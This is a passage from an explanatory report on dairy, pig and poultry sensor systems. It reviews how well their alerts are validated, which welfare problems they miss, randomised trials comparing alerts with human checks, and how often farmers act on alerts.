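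The remedy is external validation, which tests a product on animals from herds not used to develop it. Stygar, Gómez and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies*, searched the market in 2020 and found 129 products that could help assess the welfare of dairy cattle. Only 18 (14 percent) had been externally validated. The rate was 30 percent for accelerometers, the movement sensors in collars and tags, and 10 percent or less for cameras, scales, milk sensors and boluses. A third of the validation studies had an author who had helped develop the product or represented the company, so even the 14 percent overstates how much independent testing there was. Two thirds of the studies took place on research farms.

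Pig farmers have even less evidence to rely on. *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* (Gómez, Stygar and colleagues, 2021) found external validation for 5 percent of 83 products. Of 111 validation studies, eight used animals from outside the development herd. Tuyttens and colleagues cite another review in which 23 percent of publications on pig monitoring included proper validation, presumably by a different standard. For respiratory disease, *Can We Reliably Detect Respiratory Diseases through Precision Farming?* (Garrido, Sato and colleagues, 2023) found few technologies for cattle, pigs or poultry that performed well in field conditions against a reliable reference test. These counts are several years old, and products may have improved since. But *Precision Livestock Farming Applied to Swine Farms* (Trabachini, Moreira and colleagues,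 2025) still lists the lack of standardised metrics among the main obstacles in the pig sector.

Few makers pay for such tests, probably because of competition. Tuyttens and colleagues point out that thorough testing raises the price and delays the launch, so a competitor who skips it gains an advantage. They suggest quality guidelines for validation, and regulations or contracts that make manufacturers liable when a poorly validated system causes losses.

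A validated product can still produce poor alerts. The company behind the ear tags on the North Dakota heifers was among the three with the most external trials in the review by Stygar and colleagues. Those trials mostly test whether a device correctly recognises a behaviour, such as rumination. The review found that sensors did well on rumination, lying and standing, and less well on walking and on tasks closer to diagnosis, such as detecting mastitis. An alert adds a further step, inferring from reduced rumination that a cow may be ill, and the German ear tag often went wrong at that step. Farmers who read that a tag is validated need to ask which of the two steps the trials tested.

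### Harms that no product looks for

Accuracy figures cover only the problems that a system is built to detect. For many others there is no alert to evaluate.

Lameness is the clearest case, because it is common and painful and people overlook most of it. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a 2016 count of at least eleven accelerometer systems on sale for detecting heat and only two sensors for detecting lameness. In the 2019 Italian survey mentioned earlier, nearly half of farms had automated heat detection and almost none monitored locomotion. Studies have found commercial heat sensors at least as accurate as people watching the cows. Heat detection also pays, because a missed heat delays the next pregnancy. A farmer who believes that 7 percent of the herd is lame, when a trained observer would say 36 percent, has little reason to buy a lameness detector. Tuyttens and colleagues add that farmers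 generally consider their animals' welfare already adequate, and may fear that better records would expose them to inspection.

The bias seems to arise when research is turned into commercial products. *A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector* (Rowe, Dawkins and Gebhardt-Henrich, 2019) found that poultry researchers had concentrated more on health and welfare than on production. Tuyttens and colleagues agree that much research on PLF aims to improve welfare, but say that the systems that reach the market and sell are mostly those that raise output or make the farmer's life easier. It would therefore be unfair to accuse the engineers of not caring about welfare.

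Research has gaps too. Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming*, reviewed 144 studies and sorted the 100 that dealt with precision livestock farming by the thirteen welfare indicators that the European Commission has proposed for farms. Behaviour, a broad category that includes feeding and social contact, accounted for 27 studies, heat stress for 20, disease for 13 and locomotion for 12. Three covered comfort while resting, one covered stocking density, and none covered antimicrobial use or the human-animal relationship.

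The missing work on drug use is less worrying than it looks, since farms record treatments in other software and hardly need a sensor for them. Pastorelly and colleagues attribute the gap on the human-animal relationship to its complexity, which makes it difficult to measure automatically in a standard way. Their count of zero studies may be too low, because they searched one database and excluded studies of behaviour that did not include physiological measurements. Those criteria could have ruled out a project that used cameras to record how close cows let people come. Still, if sensors lead people to spend less time with animals, the effect would show up first in the human-animal relationship, which hardly anyone is using sensors to measure.

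The alerts also miss how animals feel. Gómez and colleagues found no technologies for assessing the emotional states of pigs, and Stygar and colleagues rated the available dairy monitoring products as having little potential to show whether cows can behave normally. Tuyttens and colleagues acknowledge that human welfare inspections have a similar bias towards injury and disease, but worry that sensors will amplify it by favouring the measurable over the meaningful. If "welfare" comes to mean whatever sensors measure, closely controlled indoor housing will score well because it protects animals from physical harm, while the freedom animals have in less controlled systems will not be counted.

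### When the average becomes the norm

Software also needs a baseline for what is normal, and the easiest source is the herd itself. In the five UK herds, the software added up each cow's eating and rumination time every day and flagged any cow that fell more than one standard deviation below the herd's average for that day. If the times follow a bell curve, it flags about one cow in six on any day, whether the herd is doing well or badly.

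Suppose the cows in a herd spend an average of 800 minutes a day eating and ruminating, with a standard deviation of 100, and the system sends an alert when a cow falls more than one standard deviation below the average. A cow at 650 minutes is below the threshold of 700, so she triggers an alert. If a bad batch of feed then cuts every cow's time by 150 minutes, the average drops to 650 and the threshold to 550, and a cow at 650 minutes no longer triggers an alert. Because the threshold falls with the average, the system can miss a problem that affects the whole herd.

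Alerts that compare each cow with the rest of her herd might have missed a problem in the Netherlands that Tuyttens and colleagues describe in another context. On several farms, whole herds began to avoid part of the barn and crowd together elsewhere, for reasons nobody could explain. The cows stood more, lay down less, and ate and drank less, which increased their risk of lameness. Compared with other farms, the affected ones were more likely to have milking robots, a recently built barn and a history of investigating stray electrical current. A collar can record lying and eating time, but no cow would stand out if the whole herd changed in the same way.

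Tuyttens and colleagues argue more generally that developers naturally design for the most common problems in their usual form. Their systems may miss an unusual problem, or a common one that a particular animal expresses in its own way, because they are not designed to detect it.

### Can general signals catch the unforeseen?

Tuyttens and colleagues themselves offer a good reply to this. A system can detect a problem that no one anticipated if it measures something that many problems disturb. Welfare researchers call such measures "iceberg" indicators, because one visible sign reflects much that is hidden. Rumination is a natural candidate. A system can also compare each animal with its own past, so that it flags a cow whose rumination drops sharply, even if half the herd ruminates no more than she does. In the German trial, no one had to specify which illness to look for, yet six days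 before calving, the cows that had both an alert and a diagnosis were already ruminating about half an hour less per day than the unflagged cows.

Signals that respond to many kinds of trouble also respond to normal events such as calving and heat, which is why the same trial had 37 healthy cows on its visiting list. These signals also miss some illness, judging by the fevers in that trial and the nine heifers that had foot rot but triggered no alert.

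Software that compares an animal with its own past has a different weakness in that it cannot detect a condition that was there from the start. If a cow is already lame when she gets her collar, her baseline includes the lameness. The software can also miss a slow decline if the baseline moves. If a cow ruminates five minutes less each day and the software compares her with her average over the previous seven days, she is never more than 20 minutes below that average, which is well within the normal day-to-day variation of about 44 minutes. After a month she is ruminating 150 minutes less per day, and the software has not sent an alert.

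Comparing her with the herd as well would probably catch her, which is a good reason to use both methods, as some products do. Even together, the two methods fail if the whole herd declines slowly or has lived in poor conditions from the beginning. A fixed standard from outside the farm would help in those cases, such as the seven to eight hours of rumination a day that is normal for a healthy adult cow. But someone has to choose that standard, and there is no agreed number of minutes for comfort, fear or boredom.

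Besides better signals, Tuyttens and colleagues therefore want developers to state which aspects of welfare their data cannot cover and to stop claiming that a system assesses welfare as a whole. They also want an experienced person to keep assessing the animals by hand. That would help a farm learn how many sick animals its system misses, since the only way to find out is to examine animals without alerts.

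## Are animals better off when sensors decide which ones get examined?

Accuracy figures can't show whether monitoring helps the animals. A tag that misses a third of the sick cows may still leave a herd better off if people used to miss half of them, and a very accurate tag does no good if nobody treats the cows it flags. A direct test randomly assigns animals to sensors or human checks and compares how they fare. Julio Giordano's group at Cornell University has done this twice with dairy cows in the weeks after calving. Sensors did about as well as people in one trial and better in the other, mostly because the human checks in the two trials were very different.

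### Alerts against a daily examination

Perez, Cabrera and Giordano (2023), in *Effects of targeted clinical examination based on alerts from automated health monitoring*, compared examinations prompted by alerts with about the most thorough routine a large dairy can keep up. They assigned the cows to groups at random a month before calving. The 625 cows in the examination group had a full clinical examination every day from the third to the tenth day after calving. From then until day 21, staff examined a cow only if her milk yield dropped or she looked ill to someone walking through the pen before milking.

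The 624 cows in the alert group had no routine examinations. Staff examined a cow if her neck tag or the milk meter produced an alert, or if she looked ill on the walk-through. According to Ag Proud, the researchers kept the walk-through because an earlier study had shown that some cows with clinical disease never trigger an alert.

Staff diagnosed a disorder in 17 percent of the examination group and 14 percent of the alert group. The researchers found no significant difference in milk yield or in the number of cows leaving the herd up to 150 days after calving, and no difference in pregnancies from the first insemination.

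About 106 cows were diagnosed in the group examined daily and 87 in the alert group. Cows were assigned to the groups at random, so similar numbers were presumably ill in each, and perhaps 19 cows in the alert group had a disorder that nobody found. Giordano thinks these were mostly mild cases of mastitis or metritis, an infection of the womb, which change rumination and activity too little to set off an alert.

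An early conference report on the trial, *Effect of automating health monitoring on detection of health disorders*, gives some support to this. Its totals cover illness up to day 30 and are higher, at 30.4 percent with daily examinations and 25.3 percent with alerts, though the nine extra days probably explain only part of the increase. Staff diagnosed slightly less metritis and mastitis in the alert group, but slightly more displaced stomachs, a serious condition that a sensor ought to catch (1.6 percent with alerts and 1.1 percent with daily examinations). The widest gap for any single disease was in ketosis, at 8.7 percent with daily examinations and 6.1 percent with alerts. All the differences for single diseases were small enough to be chance.

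Between 15 and 20 percent of the sick cows in the alert group, or 13 to 17 of the 87, never had an alert, and staff found them by eye. Alerts alone would have led staff to about 70 sick cows, roughly two thirds of the number found by daily examinations. That is fairly close to the 71 percent caught by the German ear tag in the previous section, which came from a different maker. Perez and colleagues conclude that the alert programme needed visual observation to match the intensive one. This is a sensible inference, but the trial did not test it, because no group of cows relied on alerts alone.

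Healthy cows gained from being left alone. The trial almost certainly took place at Oakwood Dairy, the New York farm described earlier, since the design, number of cows and funder all match. The herd manager told Farm Progress that staff used to check 15 to 35 cows a day in headlocks and now check between none and ten, which helps to explain the large saving in working hours noted above. The trial may understate the benefit to cows, because the two groups lived in the same pens, and some cows in the alert group may have stood locked up while staff examined their neighbours.

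### Alerts against a daily look

In Giordano's other trial, sensors replaced a much lighter routine. In one group of 597 recently calved cows, someone walked through the pen every day, and only cows that looked ill were examined. Another 607 cows wore the neck tag, and staff examined them only if the tag or a drop in milk yield produced an alert. The alert group had no daily walk-through, so the trial compared sensors alone with visual checks alone.

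Ag Proud reports that the alerts led to about 50 percent more examinations. Staff diagnosed and treated more cows, and more cows spent time in the hospital pen, where farms keep cows under treatment. Cows in the alert group also gave 1.5 kg more milk per day for the first three weeks, and the farm culled fewer of them in that time. The researchers had expected better health to improve fertility too, but saw no benefit at the first insemination.

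A 2026 economic analysis by Giordano's group, described in Bovine Veterinarian's *The Cost of Missing Sick Fresh Cows*, probably uses the same herd as the trial. It compares the same two routines in 1,192 cows on a commercial dairy in Colorado, against 1,204 in the trial, and finds a nearly identical milk gap of 28 kg over 20 days, or 1.4 kg a day. Ag Proud also mentioned in 2024 that the group was working on the economics of its results. However, staff in the 2026 analysis examined 61 percent of the alert group and 24 percent of the other, or two and a half times as many, while in the trial they examined only half as many again. One count may be of cows and the other of examinations. If the herd is the same, the analysis adds detail to the trial but does not replicate it.

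| Out of every 100 cows | Picked out by a daily look | Picked out by alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 24 | 61 |
| Diagnosed with a disorder | 22 | 37 |
| Treated | 20 | 33 |
| Sold or dead by day 100 | 17 | 12 |

Nearly every cow picked out on the walk-through was ill, but the person doing it missed many sick cows. The alerts led staff to examine 37 more cows, of which 15 were ill. That is two or three extra examinations for each additional sick cow found, fewer than the German ear tag would need, although the alert rules here also used milk yield.

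On this farm, sensors increased the attention that people gave to cows, although sensors are often expected to reduce it. This holds at least if attention means going up to a cow and examining her. People examined more than twice as many cows as they would have chosen to by eye.

### What the sensors replaced

The two trials used the same brand of neck tag and similar alert rules, but different human routines for comparison:

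| | Alerts plus a daily look, against daily examination | Alerts alone, against a daily look |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 624 and 625 | 607 and 597 |
| Examinations | Fewer with alerts | More with alerts |
| Cows diagnosed | Slightly fewer with alerts | More with alerts |
| Milk | No clear difference | 1.5 kg a day more with alerts, for three weeks |
| Leaving the herd | No clear difference | Fewer with alerts |

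Giordano told Farm Progress in 2019 that the technology's value would depend on the farm. A farm that already examines its cows intensively can save labour and handling, while one that does not can find more of its sick cows. Oakwood saved a great deal of work without any measurable gain in health, and the Colorado dairy got healthier cows by doing more work. A salesperson who promises both benefits at once is combining the results of two trials that had different starting points.

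The lighter routine is the relevant comparison for most New York dairies because they also choose cows by eye, and many do it less carefully than the trial staff did. The sensors might help those less careful farms even more than they helped the Colorado dairy.

Neither trial compared alerts alone with alerts plus a daily look, which is the choice facing a farmer who has bought the collars. We can make a rough guess from the share of sick cows that staff found only by eye in the examination trial. If alerts alone also missed 15 to 20 percent of the cases in Colorado that the two methods together would have caught, a daily look would have added seven to nine sick cows to the 37 that staff found in every 100. The alert rules and the farms differed, so the true number could be quite different, but walking through one pen takes little work compared with 61 examinations.

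The trials also did not compare sensors with a better human routine that doesn't involve examining every cow, such as two walk-throughs a day by a trained person with an examination straight afterwards. As described earlier, organised checks every two weeks improved lameness without sensors, and a better routine might have a similar effect here.

### Where the extra milk came from

The 1.5 kg of extra milk is the strongest evidence that the cows benefited. Diagnosis alone can't have caused it, because finding more mild cases changes which cows count as sick but doesn't raise the whole group's average yield unless somebody acts on the diagnoses.

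According to Bovine Veterinarian, the researchers suggest that the gap reflects sick cows that the walk-through missed and nobody treated. But Ag Proud reports that cows without a diagnosis gave the same amount of milk in both groups, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If the walk-through missed 15 sick cows in every 100, those cows made up about a fifth of the undiagnosed cows in that group and should have lowered their average. Perhaps each lost only a little milk. If each gave 3 kg less a day, the average would fall by about 0.6 kg, which the researchers might not have been able to detect.

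Giordano raises delay as another possible cause. Under the farm's procedures, staff did not examine a cow that looked ill on the walk-through until the next day. If the wait made the illness worse, some of the extra milk came from prompt treatment, and the farm could have had it without buying tags. The trial cannot separate the effect of prompt treatment from the effect of using sensors to choose which cows to examine. Examining the cows that looked ill on the same day would have made the comparison fairer to the staff.

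### How far the results carry

Both trials took place under good conditions for sensors. Researchers had written instructions for responding to every alert, and staff were there each day to follow them. In a busy week on an ordinary farm, staff may respond to an alert late or never read it.

Each trial also covered only one farm, and both used the same manufacturer's neck tag with milk meters in the parlour. An ear tag without milk data could do worse. In the German trial of such a tag, some fevers in the sensor group probably went unnoticed, even though alerts and daily checks led to almost the same number of diagnoses.

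Staff almost certainly knew which group a cow was in, since that decided whether they examined her. This is more likely to have affected culling than milk yield, which a meter records, because a person decides which cows to sell and may be more patient with a cow that has just been treated. Bovine Veterinarian's figures for cows leaving the herd also combine sales and deaths. Farms often sell a cow because she no longer gives enough milk to pay for her feed, so some of the difference between 17 and 12 percent may be the milk gain counted again. Separate figures for deaths would be a better measure of how the cows fared.

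Milk yield is an indirect measure of welfare. Illness reduces yield, so a sick cow whose milk recovers has probably got better, but her yield doesn't show how long she was in pain before treatment or how she coped with the hospital pen. Some of the 13 extra cows treated in every 100 might have recovered without drugs. For the 22 extra healthy cows that staff examined, the alert led only to being restrained, and nobody reported how they reacted. The disorders in the conference report on the examination trial did not include lameness, the problem that stockpeople most clearly overlook.

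Even so, the Colorado cows seem to have been better off. They gave more milk, fewer of them left the herd, and people treated more of their illness. A critic would have to argue that the extra handling and drugs outweighed these benefits, and nothing in the reported results suggests that they did.

### Farms that nobody randomised

Ordinary farms offer a different kind of evidence because their owners decided for themselves whether to buy sensors and how to use them. In *Effect of sensor systems for cow management on milk production*, Steeneveld and colleagues (2015) analysed the records of 414 Dutch dairy farms from 2003 to 2013, of which 152 had invested in sensors and 262 had not. They compared the years before and after investment on the farms that had invested.

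Dairy farms had mixed results after investing in sensors. Udder health was measured by somatic cell count, the concentration of cells in milk, mostly white blood cells, which rises with infection. On farms with conventional milking equipment that bought mastitis sensors, the count was 10,000 cells per millilitre lower after the purchase. On farms with milking robots, it was 12,000 higher. Both changes are small compared with the European Union limit of 400,000 for farm milk. Milk production per cow was higher after the investment on robot farms and lower on conventional ones. Heat detectors did not improve reproduction, even though detecting heat is what commercial sensors do best.

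Much of this probably has little to do with the sensors. On 96 percent of the conventional farms, the owner made another big change, such as a new barn or milking system, when buying the sensors. Cows may well give less milk for a time after moving to a new barn. On the robot farms, the sensors mostly came with the robot, so robotic milking may have caused the rise in cell count.

The lack of improvement in reproduction is harder to explain away. It makes sense if the farmers had already watched for heats reasonably well and bought the detectors so they could stop. Steeneveld and colleagues found that saving labour was an important reason for investing, and they expect it to bring more economic benefit than better health or production. Those farms would then resemble Oakwood, getting the same results with less work.

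Lora and colleagues (2020) used a survey of 964 farms in north-eastern Italy to compare 50 that had sensors for at least milk yield and heat with 50 similar farms that had none. All had between 50 and 150 mostly Holstein cows in loose housing. Over three years the farms with sensors had higher milk production. When the researchers sorted all 100 farms into three groups by performance alone, the best group had the largest share of sensor users. But a few farms with sensors were in the worst group, and the researchers conclude that installing sensors is "not a guarantee of better herd performance".

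This comparison can't show that the sensors caused the higher yields, because the researchers did not know when each farm installed its system and so could not look at the years before installation. Good herd managers may be more likely to buy equipment, or farms with problems may buy sensors to fix them.

These farm studies also provide little evidence about the kind of monitoring tested in the Cornell trials. Most of the Italian sensors recorded milk yield, and only 3.4 percent of the surveyed farms recorded rumination. Citing earlier Dutch work, Lora and colleagues add that farms often have more sophisticated sensors because they came with a milking robot or at a good price, rather than because the farmer chose them. A farmer who never wanted a mastitis sensor is unlikely to change the daily routine because of it. The lack of clear health gains on ordinary farms could therefore mean either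 that health monitoring does not work outside trials or that few of these farms were actually monitoring health.

*Characterization of Dutch dairy farms using sensor systems for cow management* (2015) found fewer labour hours per cow on farms with sensors. This fits the worry that the technology reduces people's time with animals, although farms short of labour may be the ones that buy it. Critics such as Tuyttens and colleagues expect farmers to use the saved hours to keep more cows, but the study found no difference in herd growth between farms with and without sensors in this sample at the time.

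### Profit as a guide

Farmers will decide partly on money, and the financial evidence is more favourable. In the 2026 analysis of the Colorado cows, alerts gained about $11 per cow over the first 100 days, after the cost of monitoring and extra treatment. The gain came from extra milk and longer survival in the herd. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations with different prices for milk, feed, calves, replacement cows and drugs, and alerts were more profitable in 80 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model. The simulations show that the gain would survive a bad milk market, but not that another farm, with other cows and staff, would get the extra milk.

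Economic studies of wearable sensors used to cover health monitoring only rarely. Pfrombeck and colleagues (2025) note that these studies had concentrated on heat detection.

McFadden and Raff estimate that robotic milking, or any two or more of the precision technologies they studied, raises a dairy's net returns by 13 percent on average across the US industry. That figure combines very different machines and does not measure health. Higher returns could come from healthier cows, as in Colorado, or from paying fewer people to look after them. The Colorado result is encouraging for the animals because the profit depended on finding and treating sick cows. A farmer there who ignored the alerts would have paid for the tags and lost most of the gain.

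### Births, pigs and chickens

What the sensor replaces also matters for calving alarms, which warn the farmer that a cow is about to give birth. Common types sit on her tail or in her vagina. The alarm requires no diagnosis, but someone has to reach the cow in time to help if the calf is stuck. A large dairy with a worker in the calving pen all night has little to gain. On a small farm where everyone is asleep, the alarm may save a calf if the farmer gets up. A farmer who buys the alarm to replace regular night rounds loses a check that would also have caught a cow whose alarm had failed or fallen off. The outcomes to compare would be stillbirths and difficult calvings, which reflect welfare more directly than milk production does.

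A trial like Giordano's is much harder to run with pigs and chickens. His group could divide 1,200 cows on one farm because each cow wore her own tag and was examined individually. A cough microphone picks up sound from a whole pen, and pigs in the same building share its air, so treating one pen early may protect the pen next door and blur the comparison. A fair test would have to compare barns that get alerts with barns that don't. A barn of 20,000 broilers would then count as one case, because the birds share ventilation, feed and staff, and any disease that gets in can reach all of them. A trial with ten barns in each group would therefore have a sample size of 20.

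Berckmans's cough monitor, described earlier, showed how slowly a farmer reacted without alerts, but there was no comparison group of pigs whose farmer received them. A trial with many barns would measure whether alerts reduce coughing or antibiotic use. In a flock of 20,000 broilers, a farmer responds to an alert by changing the ventilation or putting medicine in the water, rather than by examining individual birds. Healthy birds therefore get the medicine along with the sick ones.

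## What do farmers do when an alert arrives?

In the Cornell trials, staff examined the flagged cows because the researchers had given them written instructions. On a farm without researchers, the stockperson decides whether to examine a flagged cow. In *Ethical and practical trade-offs in AI- and sensor-based disease detection*, a talk at a conference on AI in animal science, Roelofs and van Knegsel (2026) said that researchers have measured the technical performance of these systems well but know less about their effects on farmers' decisions and on the animals. One of the few studies to count those decisions took place in Kentucky.

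### A year of alerts on four farms

Eckelkamp and Bewley (2020), in *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology*, followed 1,171 cows on four commercial dairies from October 2015 to October 2016. Each cow wore a leg tag that recorded her steps and lying time, and a neck collar that recorded her eating time. If any of these fell at least 30 percent below her ten-day average, she went on a daily list of cows that might be sick or injured. The farmers then sorted the alerts by whether they believed the alert and looked at the cow, believed it but did not look, or doubted it and did not look.

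The system generated 24,012 alerts that year. The farmers believed 55 percent of them, doubted 8 percent, and recorded no judgement on more than a third. They went to look at the cow after 21 percent of the alerts. An earlier conference poster, Eckelkamp and Bewley's *Producer perception of precision dairy monitoring technology health alerts*, shows that they believed all the alerts they checked. So for about a third of all alerts, the farmers accepted that something had changed but did not go to look at the cow.

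The poster breaks down a slightly larger total of 25,027 alerts by farm. The daily averages in the table are each farm's total divided by the days in the year.

| | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 18 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Believed, cow checked | 2% | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Believed, cow not checked | 42% | 45% | 32% | 17% |
| Doubted, cow not checked | 4% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
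| No response recorded | 52% | 38% | 20% | 38% |

All four farms received about the same number of alerts, but Farm 4 checked 2,996 of them and Farm 1 only 105. Distrust doesn't explain the difference, since Farm 3 doubted the most alerts and still checked far more than Farm 1, which doubted few. Staffing, barn layout or one manager's habits might explain it, but four farms are too few to tell.

The 21 percent figure could be too low or too high. Some alerts without a recorded response may have led to a check that nobody wrote down, and the share rises to 33 percent if we count only the alerts that farmers sorted. But the farmers were reporting their own behavior to researchers, so they may have overstated how often they looked.

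One sick cow can also cause several alerts. Suppose a cow that normally eats for five hours a day falls ill and eats for three. She is 40 percent below her ten-day average and goes on the alert list. Each day of eating less lowers that average, and by the fifth day three hours is only 29 percent below it. The alerts therefore stop after four days, even if she is no better. A farmer who examined her on the first day and kept her in mind for the next three has checked only a quarter of her alerts but has not neglected her.

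### Why a believed alert goes unchecked

The farmers believed that the cow's behaviour had changed, but not necessarily that she was ill. According to the poster, they left cows unchecked because the change was too small to worry them, they had no time, the weather had changed, or a hoof trimmer or vet had been at work that day. A cow that has spent the morning waiting for the hoof trimmer has eaten and rested less, and the collar correctly records this, but the farmer already knows why and has no reason to check her.

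Tuyttens and colleagues interpret the 21 percent as a sign that farmers have little confidence in the technology. (They credit the figure to Hogeveen and colleagues, who ran a different study, described below.) That interpretation fits poorly with the finding that farmers doubted only 8 percent of the alerts. If they lacked confidence, it was in inferring illness from changed behaviour, a step where the German ear tag also often failed. More accurate sensors would then do little to get cows checked, because these farmers already trusted the measurements.

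Eckelkamp and Bewley conclude that an alert has to be one the farmer can act on. Reduced lying time set off the most alerts, but it can be hard to act on. A cow may lie down less because her foot hurts, the weather is hot or she is in heat, and a farmer who checks on her may see only that she is standing. The farmers were more likely to check a cow when she ate less, moved less or changed in several ways at once.

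Farmers were also more likely to check a cow if she had recently calved, if there were 20 or fewer alerts that day, or if it was a weekday. Favouring recently calved cows makes sense, because they are at the greatest risk. The weekend gap is harder to defend, since cows presumably fall ill as often on weekends as on weekdays. It suggests that the checks depended on the farmer's time as well as the cow's need. The finding about 20 alerts is ambiguous, because a long list may discourage farmers, but a heatwave or a day of hoof trimming also produces a long list, and on those days the farmer has a good explanation for most of the alerts.

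As the year went on, the farmers became more likely to ignore alerts completely. Kleen and Guatteo describe this as habituation in *Precision Livestock Farming: What Does It Contain and What Are the Perspectives?* (2023), and warn that having a monitoring system does not reliably show that a farm's animals are doing better. But farmers can also ignore alerts because they have learned which ones matter. Hostiou, Fagon and colleagues describe a study of French farms with milking robots in *Impact of precision livestock farming on work and human-animal interactions* (2017). Every farmer in the study found the alerts stressful at first, then learned to sort the important ones from the rest. Some stayed anxious because the computer could call them at any moment.

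The Kentucky farmers do not seem to have been sorting alerts in this way. A farmer who sorts still reads an alert before deciding not to act on it, but these farmers increasingly gave no response. They may have tired of filling in the researchers' form, which would make the decline look worse than it was.

### How well do farmers choose?

If farmers check only some alerts, it matters whether they pick the right ones. Hogeveen's *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013) describes a Dutch student project that examined every flagged cow, including those the farmer had passed over. The seven farms, all around one village, used the same make of milking robot. Nobody handles the udder during milking on such farms, so farmers depend on the robots' alerts to find mastitis.

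The researchers visited each farm five times, asked the farmer about that day's alerts, and then checked the milk from all four udder quarters of every cow on the alert list. Of the 421 alerts, 39 were for cows with clinical mastitis, 128 were for cows with a milder form that shows up only in a test, and 254 were for cows with no mastitis.

The farmers had checked 15 of the 421, or just under 4 percent. Ten of those 15 had clinical mastitis, so the farmers had yet to find 29 of the 39 cases, or 74 percent. The Dutch farming press reported the 74 percent figure after Hogeveen tweeted it.

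But the farmers chose well which alerts to check. Two thirds of the alerts they checked were clinical mastitis, against 7 percent of those they skipped. Fifteen random checks would have found one or two cases. The farmers looked for a worrying change in a cow's yield, a failed milking, or clots on the robot's milk filter together with an abnormal electrical reading of the milk. A person has to go and look at the filter, so part of their skill was combining the alerts with physical evidence from the barn.

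Farmers' reasons for skipping alerts were also partly sound. One reason was that the same cow kept appearing on the list. Repeat alerts were much less likely than new ones to indicate clinical mastitis (9 of 194, compared with 30 of 227), but a farmer who skipped every repeat would have missed nine cases.

To catch every case of clinical mastitis, farmers would have had to check about 12 alerts per farm per day for roughly one cow with the disease. Hogeveen does not know how much harm the missed cases did. Some may have cleared up on their own, and the farmers may have caught others a few days later. The missed cases did create a problem with the milk, because EU rules bar the sale of visibly abnormal milk. The farmers had to be motivated to take part, so less interested farmers may check even less.

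Farmers can also read their lists regularly and still visit few cows. In *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices for and satisfaction with the detection* (2023), 68 percent of 47 Bavarian farmers with milking robots said they went through the warning list twice a day. The median time they spent on it was five minutes a day. That is hardly enough time to find a dozen cows and examine their udders, although some farmers may not have counted these visits in their answer.

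### How many sick cows does a person reach?

The share of ill cows that get a follow-up check depends on both the system's accuracy and how often people respond to its alerts. The German ear tag flagged 71 percent of the cows that fell ill after calving. If a person checks 21 percent of alerts, whether or not the cow is ill, about 15 percent of the ill cows get a follow-up check (0.71 × 0.21). In the earlier example of 100 recently calved cows with 30 ill, the tag flags 21 of the ill cows and a person checks four or five of them.

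This illustration is rough because the two figures come from different systems, countries and groups of cows. The Kentucky farmers checked recently calved cows more often than other cows, so 21 percent is probably too low for the cows in the example. An ill cow may also trigger several alerts, which gives her more than one chance of a visit.

Farmers do not check at random. The tag produced 58 alerts in that group of 100, so a farmer who checks 21 percent of them makes 12 visits. If all 12 went to ill cows, the farmer would reach 40 percent of the 30 ill cows. The actual share on a farm like this should be between 15 and 40 percent. The Dutch farmers' choices suggest it is well above 15 percent, but a cow with a fever or a digestive upset leaves no sign on the milk filter to guide the choice.

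Farms differ so much in how often they follow up on alerts that follow-up can matter more than the tag's accuracy. If farmers used the same tag and chose which alerts to check at random, a farm like Farm 1 in Kentucky would reach about 1 percent of its ill cows, and one like Farm 4 would reach over 30 percent. Raising the tag's sensitivity from 71 to 90 percent would increase the 15 percent of ill cows reached to only 19 percent.

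In the Colorado trial, alerts led staff to examine 61 of every 100 cows and find 37 ill, compared with 22 found by a daily walk-through. If staff had examined only 21 percent of those 61 cows, they would have found at most 13 sick ones, fewer than the daily walk-through did. A farm that gives up its walk-through when it buys collars, and then follows up one alert in five, could easily end up treating fewer sick cows than before.

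### Acting without looking

Many farmers act on heat alerts without seeing the cow. *Survey of reproduction management on Canadian dairy farms* (Denis-Robichaud, Cerri and colleagues) collected 772 questionnaires in 2014 and found that 28 percent of the farms had activity monitors that detect heat. Of those farms, 21 percent never confirmed heat by eye before inseminating a cow, and 26 percent always did. They paid close attention to the alerts, with 92 percent consulting the monitor at least twice a day and most doing few inseminations without an alert.

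Farmers respond this way to heat alerts because they know what to do, which was not the case with the health alerts in Kentucky. They also have to act quickly, since the cow will be out of heat within a day or so. A mistake usually wastes only a dose of semen.

Relying on the alerts does not seem to harm fertility much. In the full version of the survey, published in 2016, Denis-Robichaud and colleagues compared the share of cows due to be bred that became pregnant in each three-week period. After adjusting for differences such as herd size and housing, the rate was 17.1 percent on farms that relied mainly on monitors and 17.4 percent on farms that relied mainly on watching the cows. This does not settle whether looking at a cow before insemination helps, because some of the farms with monitors confirmed heats and others did not.

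Some mistakes do more harm, such as inseminating a pregnant cow, which can end the pregnancy. The ear tags in North Dakota flagged more than half of the pregnant heifers as in heat. A farmer can't know that a system is performing this badly without checking some of the animals it flags.

*Quel impact des détecteurs automatisés des chaleurs sur mon exploitation laitière* (Bareille, Disenhaus and Bidan, 2017) presents interviews with 52 farmers in France and Scotland who had heat detectors. Eight left heat detection to the device, twelve still watched for heats routinely and confirmed the alerts, and the other 32 fell in between. Most farmers could not say whether the detector had changed their herd's results, but they were satisfied, mainly because work was more comfortable and they felt reassured. Hostiou and colleagues report another study in which 17 of 20 farmers said heat detection had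 reduced their stress. This relief benefits the farmers, but they would probably feel it whether or not the alerts were right.

Skipping the check on the cow is riskier when the farmer responds to an alert with a drug. Kleen and Guatteo fear that farmers will overuse alarms without examining the animal. They also note that a cow that software predicts will fall ill may still be healthy when a vet examines her, which leaves the vet with no diagnosis to justify a prescription. An examination gives the farmer more to go on than the alert alone, but it does not prevent every unnecessary treatment. Staff in the German mastitis study examined the flagged cows and still gave antibiotics to some that never developed visible mastitis.

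The two faults can occur in the same industry and even on the same farm. *Connecting Dairy Farms*, a project description from the Austrian university BOKU, mentions both farms that underuse their data and farms where watching dashboards displaces direct observation of the animals.

### Fewer alerts, or more useful ones

When farmers get too many alerts, raising the threshold for an alert reduces the false ones but also makes the system miss more sick animals. Every such system faces this trade-off, which Roelofs and van Knegsel describe. Kleen and Guatteo cite a study of a system for monitoring rumination and activity that its developers had tuned to give fewer than four false alerts a day per 100 cows. It detected only 30 percent of disease events.

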